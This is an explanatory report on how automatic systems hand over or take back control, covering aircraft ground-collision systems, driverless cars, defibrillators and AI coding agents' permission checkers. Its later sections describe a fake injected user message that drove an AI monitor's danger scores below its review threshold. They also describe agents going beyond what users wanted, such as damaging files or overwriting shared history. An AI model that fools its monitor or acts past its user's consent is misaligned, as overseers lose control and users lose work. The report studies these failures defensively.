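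A wrong assumption about the brakes can cause an error far larger than this margin. If a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 67 metres to stop after the brakes act. A monitor that still switched at 39 metres would let it hit the obstacle at about 51 km/h. The real car would have left its recoverable states long before the monitor switched, although the proof would still hold for the car in the model.

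Always assuming a wet road would prevent that crash but make the car brake too early in dry weather. An attentive driver who brakes at 4 metres per second squared has to start at 50 metres, but a system set for a wet road would take over at 73 metres, before that driver needs to brake.

### Why ground collision avoidance waits

Fighter aircraft have the same problem, because their pilots often fly fast towards the ground on purpose. Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on American F-16s, has saved aircraft in service, but it leaves the pilot in control for as long as it can.

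The aircraft's backup controller has one manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up hard. The monitor repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a stored map of the ground. While that path clears the ground by a set margin, the system does nothing, even if the aircraft is diving at a mountain. When the path no longer clears the ground by that margin, the system takes over, and it returns control once the aircraft is on course to miss the ground.

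Slower aircraft can't climb as steeply but can turn more tightly. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* says collision avoidance controllers for these aircraft use at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. A common approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work, then start it just before it is too late.

To decide how late an automatic recovery could start, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From the results, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just miss the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers don't consider an automatic recovery within those 1.5 seconds a nuisance, because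 an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

The designers' first goal for the system was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and preventing collisions came third. Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise put preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. They were ranked this way because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. If an early-acting system would prevent 95% of crashes but pilots used it on only 60% of flights, it would prevent about 57% of crashes, far fewer than a system that prevented 90% and stayed on.

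Waiting also leaves less room for errors in the map or the measured height. Auto GCAS therefore has a normal setting and a low-flying setting, which has smaller margins and gives less protection.

The rule to do no harm can also leave an aircraft unprotected. If a ground collision system can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, it disables itself, since an upside-down aircraft that pulled "up" would fly into the ground. This is sensible when the pilot is alert, but it doesn't help an unconscious pilot. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an evaluation of a NASA design for light aircraft, counts both wrongful shutdowns and wrongful interventions as nuisances.

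### Reducing authority in steps

A system doesn't have to go straight from full authority to none. The refund agent, for example, could have four fallbacks:

| Fallback | What the agent does | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Pays up to $20 instead of $200 | Spot checks find more errors than usual |
| Conservative policy | Pays only when a fixed rule allows it, such as when the carrier has recorded a parcel as lost | The AI model is unreliable or unavailable |
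| Safe stop | Finishes the payment in progress, saves the queue and pays nothing new | The shop's records don't match the bank's |
| Shutdown | Loses access to the account at once | An attacker may control the agent |

Shutting the agent down is the fastest option, but it isn't always the safest. If the agent is stopped after paying a customer but before recording the payment, it could pay again when it restarts. The shop should accept that risk only if letting the agent finish would be more dangerous.

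Dai and colleagues argue that a system should gain autonomy only when each safeguard has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named person to take over. For example, the shop could lower the limit to $20 and alert the duty manager when more than three of 100 randomly checked refunds are wrong. A rule such as "Reduce authority if performance is poor" doesn't meet that standard. The shop's rule would needlessly reduce the agent's authority about 2% of the time if the true error rate were 1%, and would trigger 99% of the time if the rate rose to 10%.

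Zabolotnii gives AI agents a fixed number of attempts to repair a problem. Each retry or switch to another component uses up one attempt. When none remain, the agent may only ask a person, wait in a safe state or stop. If the person doesn't answer by the deadline, the agent must wait or stop, and can't treat silence as approval. An approval becomes invalid if the evidence or software it was based on changes before the agent acts.

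This is the opposite of level 6 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale. It is suitable for an agent that orders medicine for patients who can wait, but not for ground collision avoidance.

The designer also has to decide when the system regains its authority. If it does so as soon as the warning signal clears, it may switch rapidly back and forth, which can wear out machinery or disrupt work. Some systems therefore stay in the fallback until they meet a separate condition. Auto GCAS automatically returns control to the pilot, who needs it, but the shop can keep its agent at $20 until someone has found the fault.

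### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car shouldn't continue its trip, its fallback ends in a stable state, normally with the car stopped, that reduces the risk of a crash. This state is usually called a minimal risk condition, but the first global rules for driverless vehicles call it a mitigated risk condition. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports the adoption of those rules.

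Under the proposed guidance on these rules in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. Depending on the situation and what the car can still do, it might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the highway or drive to the nearest parking space.

Safer stopping places usually take longer to reach. A car travelling at 20 metres a second can stop in its lane in 10 seconds by braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared. Reaching an exit two kilometres away takes 100 seconds, even without slowing down. If the remaining sensors will work for only 30 seconds, the car can't use the exit. The designer therefore needs evidence of how long the remaining equipment will keep working after each kind of failure.

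Reaching a minimal risk condition doesn't mean the car is safe. *ADS* (April 2026), a proposal from the engineering society SAE, pointed out that the draft rules did not require companies to report stops in unsafe places, or conflicts with other traffic on the way to a stop. A company could therefore count a car stopped just past a blind bend as a successful fallback. Some fallbacks have caused harm, so companies should also record where each car stopped, for how long, and what happened around it.

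### When refusing does harm

Refusing to act is a decision with its own drawbacks, even if the system's designers treat it as the safe default. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that needless stops are acceptable in a lift because people can almost always take the stairs. But a person in a wheelchair can't, so a needless stop harms them more than others.

Suppose a welfare agency's identity checker breaks down. The agency pays 1,000 people $200 a week each, and ten of them are making false claims. Refusing every payment for a week would save $2,000 but withhold $198,000 from the 990 people entitled to it, some of whom may be unable to pay their rent. The agency could instead pay everyone who passed the check last week and hold only the new claims. A few false claims would get through, but far fewer people would go without money they need.

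In medicine, the right default can differ between two orders from the same agent. If the patient's medication list is out of date and a pharmacist needs 40 minutes to review it, a vitamin tablet can wait. An antibiotic for a suspected bloodstream infection may be too urgent to wait, but the patient could be allergic to it. The hospital needs a faster route for urgent orders, such as a call to the doctor at the bedside, rather than holding every order in the same queue.

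A car that stops in the road delays everyone behind it, possibly including an ambulance. Suppose it blocks the only lane for ten minutes while 20 vehicles arrive each minute. By the time it moves, 200 vehicles are waiting. If 30 a minute can then get through while 20 a minute keep arriving, the queue takes another 20 minutes to clear, and the drivers lose a total of 50 hours.

The UN rules require cars to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. British proposals for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), clarify that a car may still do normal things that make others adjust their speed, such as joining a highway or waiting to turn. Without this allowance, a car might be unable to join a highway at all.

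### Testing the fallback

A fallback usually starts when something has already gone wrong, so testing it on a healthy system isn't enough. Inagaki describes a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots began to climb as soon as the ground warning sounded, but they did not retract the speed brakes (panels that slow an aircraft), which they had extended earlier. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. Tests of a recovery manoeuvre should therefore include aircraft in the wrong configuration.

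Test drivers may also have to trigger fallbacks deliberately, because ordinary driving produces few of them. Another proposal for the UN guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, encourages manufacturers to explain which fallback scenarios they tested and why they chose that number of scenarios. It drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size, though these would still be useful. By the rule of three, if 300 fallbacks produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%, but only for the mix of faults tested.

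Two fallbacks can also conflict. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone at the same time. A NASA design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may enter the zone while avoiding the ground. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that such a system takes much more time and money to build. Separate systems are easier to verify one by one, but the part that chooses between them needs especially careful testing.

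Testing one system at a time can't show what happens when many systems use their fallbacks at the same time. Suppose 500 driverless cars stop during a network failure, and each then needs three minutes of help from one of ten remote workers. The workers can help 200 cars an hour, so the last car is stuck for two and a half hours. A test with one car would have shown a delay of three minutes. The company should simulate a network failure that affects the whole fleet, and should prefer a fallback that gets most of the cars off the road without help.

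AI agents can overload a shared service in a similar way. If 1,000 agents each retry a failed request every second, they may keep the service from recovering. Longer, random waits between retries spread the load. Engineers can test these waits by shutting the service down while all the agents are running.

The most serious gap in a Simplex design is that a fault can affect the monitor as well as the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that runs the monitor and backup on a separate processor, which protects them if malware infects the main one. But this doesn't help if both processors rely on the same faulty sensor.

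If a shared sensor makes an obstacle look 10 metres farther away than it is, the monitor in the braking example will switch at 29 metres instead of 39. The car will hit the obstacle at about 39 km/h, although the monitor and the brakes have worked as designed. To find such a problem, testers have to feed the same false reading to the controller and the monitor and see whether anything detects it. A second sensor of a different type might detect it, and so might a check for readings that change impossibly fast. Auto GCAS runs similar checks on the data it receives.

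The same misleading text can fool both an AI agent and its permission checker if both read it. Zabolotnii cites a research system in which an AI monitor scored each proposed action for danger from 0 to 10 and held any that scored 3 or more for a person to review. When its developers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score for a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 attempts scored below 3. The monitor needed a source that the attacker could not alter, such as a separate record of what the user had typed. Running the monitor on another computer would not have prevented the problem.

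## Trials of how long to wait and whether a person can step in

An implanted defibrillator acts without human review when a patient's heart beats too fast for too long. It delivers either a shock or pacing, a burst of small electrical pulses that can restore a normal rhythm. A doctor chooses in advance the heart rate and waiting time that trigger treatment. Researchers have randomly assigned patients to different settings, which gives unusually strong evidence on how long an automatic system should wait before it acts.

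Doctors used to prefer short waits, even though this meant more wrong shocks, because they thought only rapid treatment would prevent sudden death (Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues, 2022, *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*).

### Faster and slower defibrillator settings

The MADIT-RIT trial tested that belief on 1,500 patients at high risk of a life-threatening heart rhythm who had not yet had one. *Reduction in inappropriate therapy and mortality through ICD programming* (Moss, Schuger and colleagues, 2012) reports the trial, which compared three settings over an average of 1.4 years. A wrong treatment here means pacing or a shock for a rhythm that was not dangerous.

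| Setting | Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | Wait at 200–249 | Wait at 250 or more | Patients with a wrong treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second | 20% | 34 of 514 |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 4% | 16 of 500 |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 5% | 21 of 486 |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups. Compared with the conventional setting, the hazard ratio for a first wrong treatment was 0.21 with the high-rate setting (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34) and 0.24 with the delayed setting (0.15 to 0.40), so both settings cut the rate of first wrong treatments by more than three quarters. For death, the ratios were 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) and 0.56 (0.30 to 1.02). The second interval just includes 1, so the evidence that the delayed setting saved lives is weaker.

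The high-rate setting, which had the clearer effect on survival, mainly raised the heart rate that triggered treatment. It left rates below 200 untreated and waited only 1.5 seconds longer at higher rates. The delayed setting waited much longer, but its wait shrank from a minute to 2.5 seconds as the heart rate rose, because a faster rhythm usually leaves less time before the patient collapses.

Only 71 patients died in the whole trial, and the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) called the results "hypothesis generating". Another trial, ADVANCE III, tested a shorter delay on 1,902 patients, some of whom had already had a dangerous rhythm. *Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* (Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues, 2013) reports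 that half the devices were set to treat the heart after 30 fast beats out of 40, and the other half after 18 out of 24. At 200 beats a minute, the 12 extra beats take 3.6 seconds.

In ADVANCE III, the longer wait cut treatments from 67 to 42 per 100 patient-years over about a year. The rate of first wrong shocks fell from 11.6 to 5.1. Deaths fell from 6.3 to 5.5 per 100 patient-years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fainting from abnormal rhythms rose from 1.9 to 3.1, which could also be due to chance. However, the confidence interval runs from 24% less fainting to more than three times as much, so the trial was too small to show that the extra seconds were harmless.

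The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) suggests that the two trials may have found different effects on deaths because they used different delays. The trials also enrolled different patients. NEJM Clinician points out that MADIT-RIT excluded people with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm that can trigger inappropriate shocks, while ADVANCE III included them. Among the 545 ADVANCE III patients with the simplest devices, the longer wait reduced deaths, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (2017). This subgroup result is weak evidence because the trial as a whole showed no clear effect on deaths.

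### Why waiting helped

Some dangerous rhythms stop without treatment. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of about 35% for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. In MADIT-RIT, the share of patients who received a treatment for a truly dangerous rhythm fell from 22% to 9% with the high-rate setting and to 6% with the delayed one. Patients with these two settings did no worse, so many of the treatments that doctors had counted as correct were probably unnecessary.

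Suppose a rhythm has a probability *s* of ending during the wait. Treating it at once may do needless harm *F*, and waiting may do extra harm *D* if the rhythm continues. Waiting is better when

*s* × *F* > (1 − *s*) × *D*.

If *s* is 35%, waiting is better when a needless treatment is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as the delay. If *s* is zero, waiting can help only by giving the device better evidence.

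The harm from a needless treatment is less certain. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019) describes a group of patients in which one wrong shock was associated with a 60% higher risk of death, and five with nearly four times the risk. However, patients with sicker hearts may receive more shocks. In a study of 1,411 patients, wrong shocks due to atrial fibrillation were linked to death but those due to a faulty wire were not, which suggests that the shock itself is not the main danger.

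Pacing may do some of the harm instead. Noordman and colleagues note that it can turn a stable fast rhythm into a faster one, or into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues wrote in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* that the cause of the lower death rate had not been fully evaluated. Pacing can still be useful before a shock. In a 2024 trial, *Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients*, Schuger, Joung and colleagues found that a single burst of pacing delayed patients' first shock, although the total number of shocks did not differ significantly.

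According to Stuart, in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty before treating, and accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms. That is sound advice for a defibrillator whose old settings made it treat too soon, but it would be bad advice for a car approaching a pedestrian, because the danger is unlikely to end by itself and within a second the car may no longer be able to stop in time. The trials also do not show that even longer waits would be better for heart patients, since neither tested a wait of more than a minute.

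Doctors were slow to adopt the high-rate and delayed settings tested in MADIT-RIT, despite good evidence for them. Martini and colleagues cite a national analysis in which doctors reprogrammed 64% of older devices within 20 months of the trial, but gave only 2% either of these settings. When their own hospital reprogrammed 193 patients' devices, none of the patients had a wrong treatment during follow-up, compared with 2.4% of 254 earlier patients. Death rates were similar. The comparison was not randomised, and nearly all the patients were men.

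People can also reduce wrong shocks without taking part in the decision to shock. Staff have weeks to find a failing wire, even though they can't review a shock within a few seconds. Fleeman and Aleong describe a trial in which staff checked some patients' devices remotely, while others came to the clinic every six months. Over 27 months, 5% of the patients checked remotely had wrong shocks, compared with 10.4% of those who came to the clinic.

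### Asking the patient before a shock

Noordman and colleagues propose letting the patient decide. Before treating the heart, the defibrillator would sound an alarm on the patient's phone or watch, and the patient could press a button to stop the treatment. A patient who had fainted wouldn't press it, so the device would go ahead. This design is level 6 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, and it has the advantage that a patient's failure to press the button is evidence that they need the shock.

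The alarm would also give the patient time to step down from a ladder or stop a car. It would repeat in case the patient's condition got worse, for instance every 10 seconds for the first minute, every minute for the next nine, and every five minutes for the next hour. A patient whose heart kept racing might have to press the button 27 times. A sensor that estimates blood pressure from the pulse could reduce that number. Above a certain heart rate, the device could ignore the button and treat the patient anyway.

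Nobody has tested the proposal on patients. Noordman and colleagues acknowledge that the phone has to be within reach, the alarm could distract a driver, some patients would find the choice frightening, and a bystander or hacker could block a shock the patient needed. They argue that a patient who does not press the button would be no worse off than today, but this is true only if the alarm fits into the time the device already spends detecting the rhythm and preparing to treat it. Most treatments now come within 10 seconds, so adding 10 seconds for an answer would double the wait for someone already unconscious.

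Wearable defibrillators already let patients stop a shock by pressing two buttons at once, and this has prevented wrong treatments. But patients can judge only whether they feel well enough to refuse. They can't tell from dizziness alone what their heart will do next, so the proposal keeps a limit they can't override.

### How quickly drivers take over

Cars that drive themselves only in some conditions rely on the driver as a backup. Takeover time runs from the car's request for the driver to take over, or from a visible hazard if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 108 km/h,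 a car travels about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds.

Much of the variation reflects how urgent the situation was. In the experiment with the slowest average, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Comparisons within the same studies show what else affected the time:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
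| Having their eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Having a longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Hearing or feeling the request, not only seeing it | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of request each come from five or fewer studies. Conditions that raised the average time also tended to widen the spread between drivers, so a designer who allows only for the average will leave out even more slow drivers in difficult conditions.

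These averages leave out much of what a designer needs to know. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions come from unusually slow drivers, whom an average hides. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and only five of the 129 studies used real cars. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that in ordinary driving, drivers start many takeovers without a request. Experiments on answering requests therefore cover only part of the problem.

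Drivers also need time after touching the brake or steering wheel before they drive well. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reports two simulator experiments in which drivers needed eight to ten seconds to steady their steering and speed. Their heart rate and skin response took longer to settle. Including the average takeover time, a typical driver needs 11 to 13 seconds to reach steady control, and a car at highway speed travels 320 to 380 metres in that time.

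Experimenters have often given distracted drivers a time budget of seven seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that this can be too short. The studies they compared recommended between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, the recommendations allowed 2.65 seconds for the takeover and a further 6-second margin for completing the manoeuvre. One experiment tested margins from three to six seconds and found that four was the shortest that kept collisions below the chosen limit.

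Liang and colleagues found that results improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, but get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car should predict each driver's takeover time, for example from where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free, and add a margin. This could work for the end of a mapped road, which the car can foresee, but if a pedestrian steps out two seconds ahead, the car can't give the driver more time and has to brake by itself.

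### When nothing happens for a long time

A backup driver may have to watch an automatic system for hours before it needs help. People are bad at this kind of task. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial and to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

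Liang and colleagues distinguish fatigue, which can come from long and monotonous watching, from drowsiness, a strong urge to sleep. A driver can be fatigued without being sleepy, but both states leave less attention for working out what is happening on the road. A longer or louder request to take over may wake a drowsy driver, but the driver still has to find out which cars have moved into the next lane. The same loss of attention is a concern when a person has to approve hundreds of an AI agent's commands.

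Takeover experiments provide little evidence of how fast this decline happens in a car. Drowsiness and the length of automated driving probably both affect takeover time, but Zhang and colleagues could not include them in their analysis because many studies did not report them. Their average takeover time of 2.72 seconds therefore can't be applied to the third hour of a quiet night drive.

Drivers may take over more slowly when they are given less to do. Average takeover time was 2.14 seconds in experiments where drivers were required to keep watching the road, and 2.80 seconds where they were not. These were mostly different experiments, so the gap may have other causes, but it remained when Zhang and colleagues allowed for differences in urgency, warnings and tasks.

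### Who should start the automation

A person who is too busy for a task can hand it to a machine, but someone has to decide when to hand it over. Inagaki describes several laboratory experiments in which people managed resources, monitored a system, and kept a moving marker on target, all at the same time. Automation could take over the marker task.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether a person or the computer should choose when to start the automation. In a 1991 experiment, Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently if they made the choice. Hilburn and colleagues found a slight loss in performance when the computer chose. But Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that leaving the choice to people was less useful when the workload could rise suddenly. In an earlier experiment, tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on even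 when they were supposed to.

The last two results are more relevant to urgent decisions. Inagaki cites the engineer William Rouse's argument that people who need help most have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Someone with enough time to instruct and supervise the machine could probably have done the job without it.

Letting the computer choose when to switch creates a different kind of work, because people may feel they have to watch for a switch at the wrong moment. The computer could switch when a particular event occurs, such as an incoming missile, which is simple to program but doesn't account for how busy the operator is. It could instead measure heart rate or pupil size, but these may reveal an overload only after it has begun. Tracking how well the operator does a less important task could give an earlier warning, since people often let that task slip first. Kaber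 and Riley showed in 1999 that this could work in a laboratory monitoring task.

### A chance to veto

In the nuclear-plant simulation mentioned earlier, a veto window (level 6) gave the shortest expected time, while acting first and then informing the operator (level 7) gave the lowest mental load. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki modelled the part of the emergency procedure that shuts off coolant flow through a particular pipe, which involves sending a command to a valve, moving the valve and checking its position.

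A veto window could be faster than acting first because an operator who stops a wrong command before it takes effect doesn't have to reverse it afterwards. The software calculated mental load from a theory that tasks interfere with each other when they need the same kind of thinking, such as when both involve words. No real operators took part, so the simulation doesn't show how often tired operators would use a veto correctly.

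A veto can also stop an action that was right. Suppose the ransomware program estimates a 20% chance of an attack and allows 30 seconds for a veto before isolating the computer. With the earlier figures, the delay adds 100 to the average loss. If the reviewer vetoes 30% of needless isolations in time, the average loss falls by 480. If they also veto 2% of necessary isolations, the extra attacks add 200, so the veto window reduces the average loss by 180 overall, not counting the reviewer's time. If they veto 5% of necessary isolations instead, the extra attacks add 500, and the window increases the average loss by 120. The window's value therefore depends more on how rarely a hurried reviewer stops a right action than on how often they stop a wrong one.

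If the window is too short for the reviewer to understand the case, they may veto everything that looks unfamiliar, or nothing at all.

### Matching people's trust to reliability

A person who can step in still has to know when to do so. Researchers have tried to help by showing the machine's confidence, explaining its errors, or giving people practice.

The most encouraging result under time pressure comes from aviation. In a 2006 experiment, McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated landing approaches with a computer aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continuously updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a first response that didn't work. However, these pilots had time to try a second response,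 which a driver with two seconds does not.

Showing people a model's confidence doesn't always improve their decisions, even when there is no hurry. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI model. When they displayed the model's confidence, people appropriately followed its predictions more often when its confidence was higher. But their final answers were no more accurate, because they had little information that the model lacked. Adding an explanation of each prediction did not help them judge when to trust it. To improve on a machine's decision, a reviewer needs information the machine lacks, such as a patient's awareness of feeling faint.

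Explaining errors can increase trust too much. In experiments published by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2003, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automatic detector. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable detector. Learning why it might make mistakes restored their trust, but also made them rely more on unreliable detectors. An explanation of why a driverless car sometimes misses a cyclist should therefore include how often this happens and in what conditions.

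Practice has the best-measured effect on how quickly drivers take over. In Zhang, de Winter and colleagues' analysis, the second takeover was one second faster than the first, which is 30 metres at highway speed. Practice also seems to help in urgent situations. Zhang and colleagues describe an analysis of six simulator experiments in which two crashed cars blocked the lane ahead. Previous experience was one of the few things that clearly predicted how quickly drivers responded.

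But drivers can respond faster without getting better at judging when to trust the automation. A driver who has just had one emergency in a simulator expects another, and drivers who could anticipate a request took over about half a second sooner. Someone who practises five takeovers in an afternoon will be more alert during the fifth than during the first real one six months later. A fair test would bring drivers back after months of uneventful driving, give them one unexpected takeover, and measure collisions as well as response time.

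## Experiments comparing human and automatic approval of AI agents' actions

Someone who approves each command of an AI coding agent can receive hundreds of requests in a day, nearly all of them harmless, whereas a driver or pilot may go hours without having to step in. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before it ran most commands or changed files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

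### Approval fatigue

An approval rate of 97% is consistent with careful review, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they do object when they read something closely. Their settings are better evidence of how careful they are. By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval requests turned off.

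People who see too many approval requests stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A tool that infers a user's preferences from a long run of approvals could therefore infer the wrong ones.

The requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a short command that runs a script looks routine, but the user would have to open the script to find out what it does. Few users have time to do that when commands arrive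 in quick succession.

### How Claude Code's permission checker works

In Claude Code's auto mode, a permission checker decides in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes how it sorts the agent's actions:

| Kind of action | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot change anything | Reading files, searching code | Runs without a check |
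| Changes files inside the project | Editing source code | Runs without a check |
| Everything else | Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project | An AI model allows or blocks it |

Edits inside the project skip the check because developers normally keep their code under version control, which records every change and can restore earlier versions. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode disables any that would let arbitrary code run unchecked.

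The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the quick check flags an action, the model checks it again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a persuasive one cannot lead the checker to a bad decision. It removes the results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. The drawback is that when an agent cancels a job by its number, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

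After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need to take about 5,000 harmless actions to be wrongly blocked twenty times. These limits can catch an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden, but they don't help when the checker wrongly allows an action, because only blocks are counted.

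In March, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. Anthropic's current Claude Code documentation, *permission modes*, says that the agent now keeps working without running the blocked action. Claude Code also blocks an action if the checker fails to return a verdict.

### The first published error rates

In March, Anthropic reported that the checker had blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, or about 40 false alarms. Anthropic also tested the checker on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the checker missed nine of them (17%).

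Fifty-two cases are too few to fix the miss rate precisely. A 95% interval can include every rate *p* for which nine misses would lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number:

(9 − 52*p*)² ≤ 1.96² × 52*p*(1 − *p*).

Given nine misses, the checker's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. At a rate of 9.4%, it would miss 4.9 actions on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so nine is about the most that chance would plausibly produce. At 29.7%, it would miss 15.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so nine is about the fewest.

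The interval accounts only for chance variation. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test leaves out harm that nobody noticed. If people and the checker tend to overlook the same things, the real miss rate is higher.

The slower check also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check would have stopped. On its own, the quick check stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the quick check alone would catch about nine of the ten dangerous ones and raise about 850 false alarms. Adding the slower check would let about one more dangerous action through and avoid about 800 false alarms. By the expected-cost reasoning used for ransomware, that is worthwhile unless a miss does more than about 800 times as much harm as a false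 alarm, which it might if the action deletes a company's main database.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

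Anthropic called the checker a clear improvement for people who had switched off all approval requests, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully reviewed every action. The number of people who did so was still unknown.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that directly compared the checker with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

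The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the checker allowed. The other two numbers follow from these:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 |

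Adding the testers' refusals to the checker's blocks would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the checker missed and 15% of those it blocked, so some commands were probably hard for both. A person who reviews everything after the checker may therefore add less protection than their separate error rates suggest.

People also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The checker's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests, but the decline also fits what Mackworth found with his dial.

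With a sample of 1,053, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The 89% is less certain if many testers saw the same command, because the checker will usually make the same decision about it each time.

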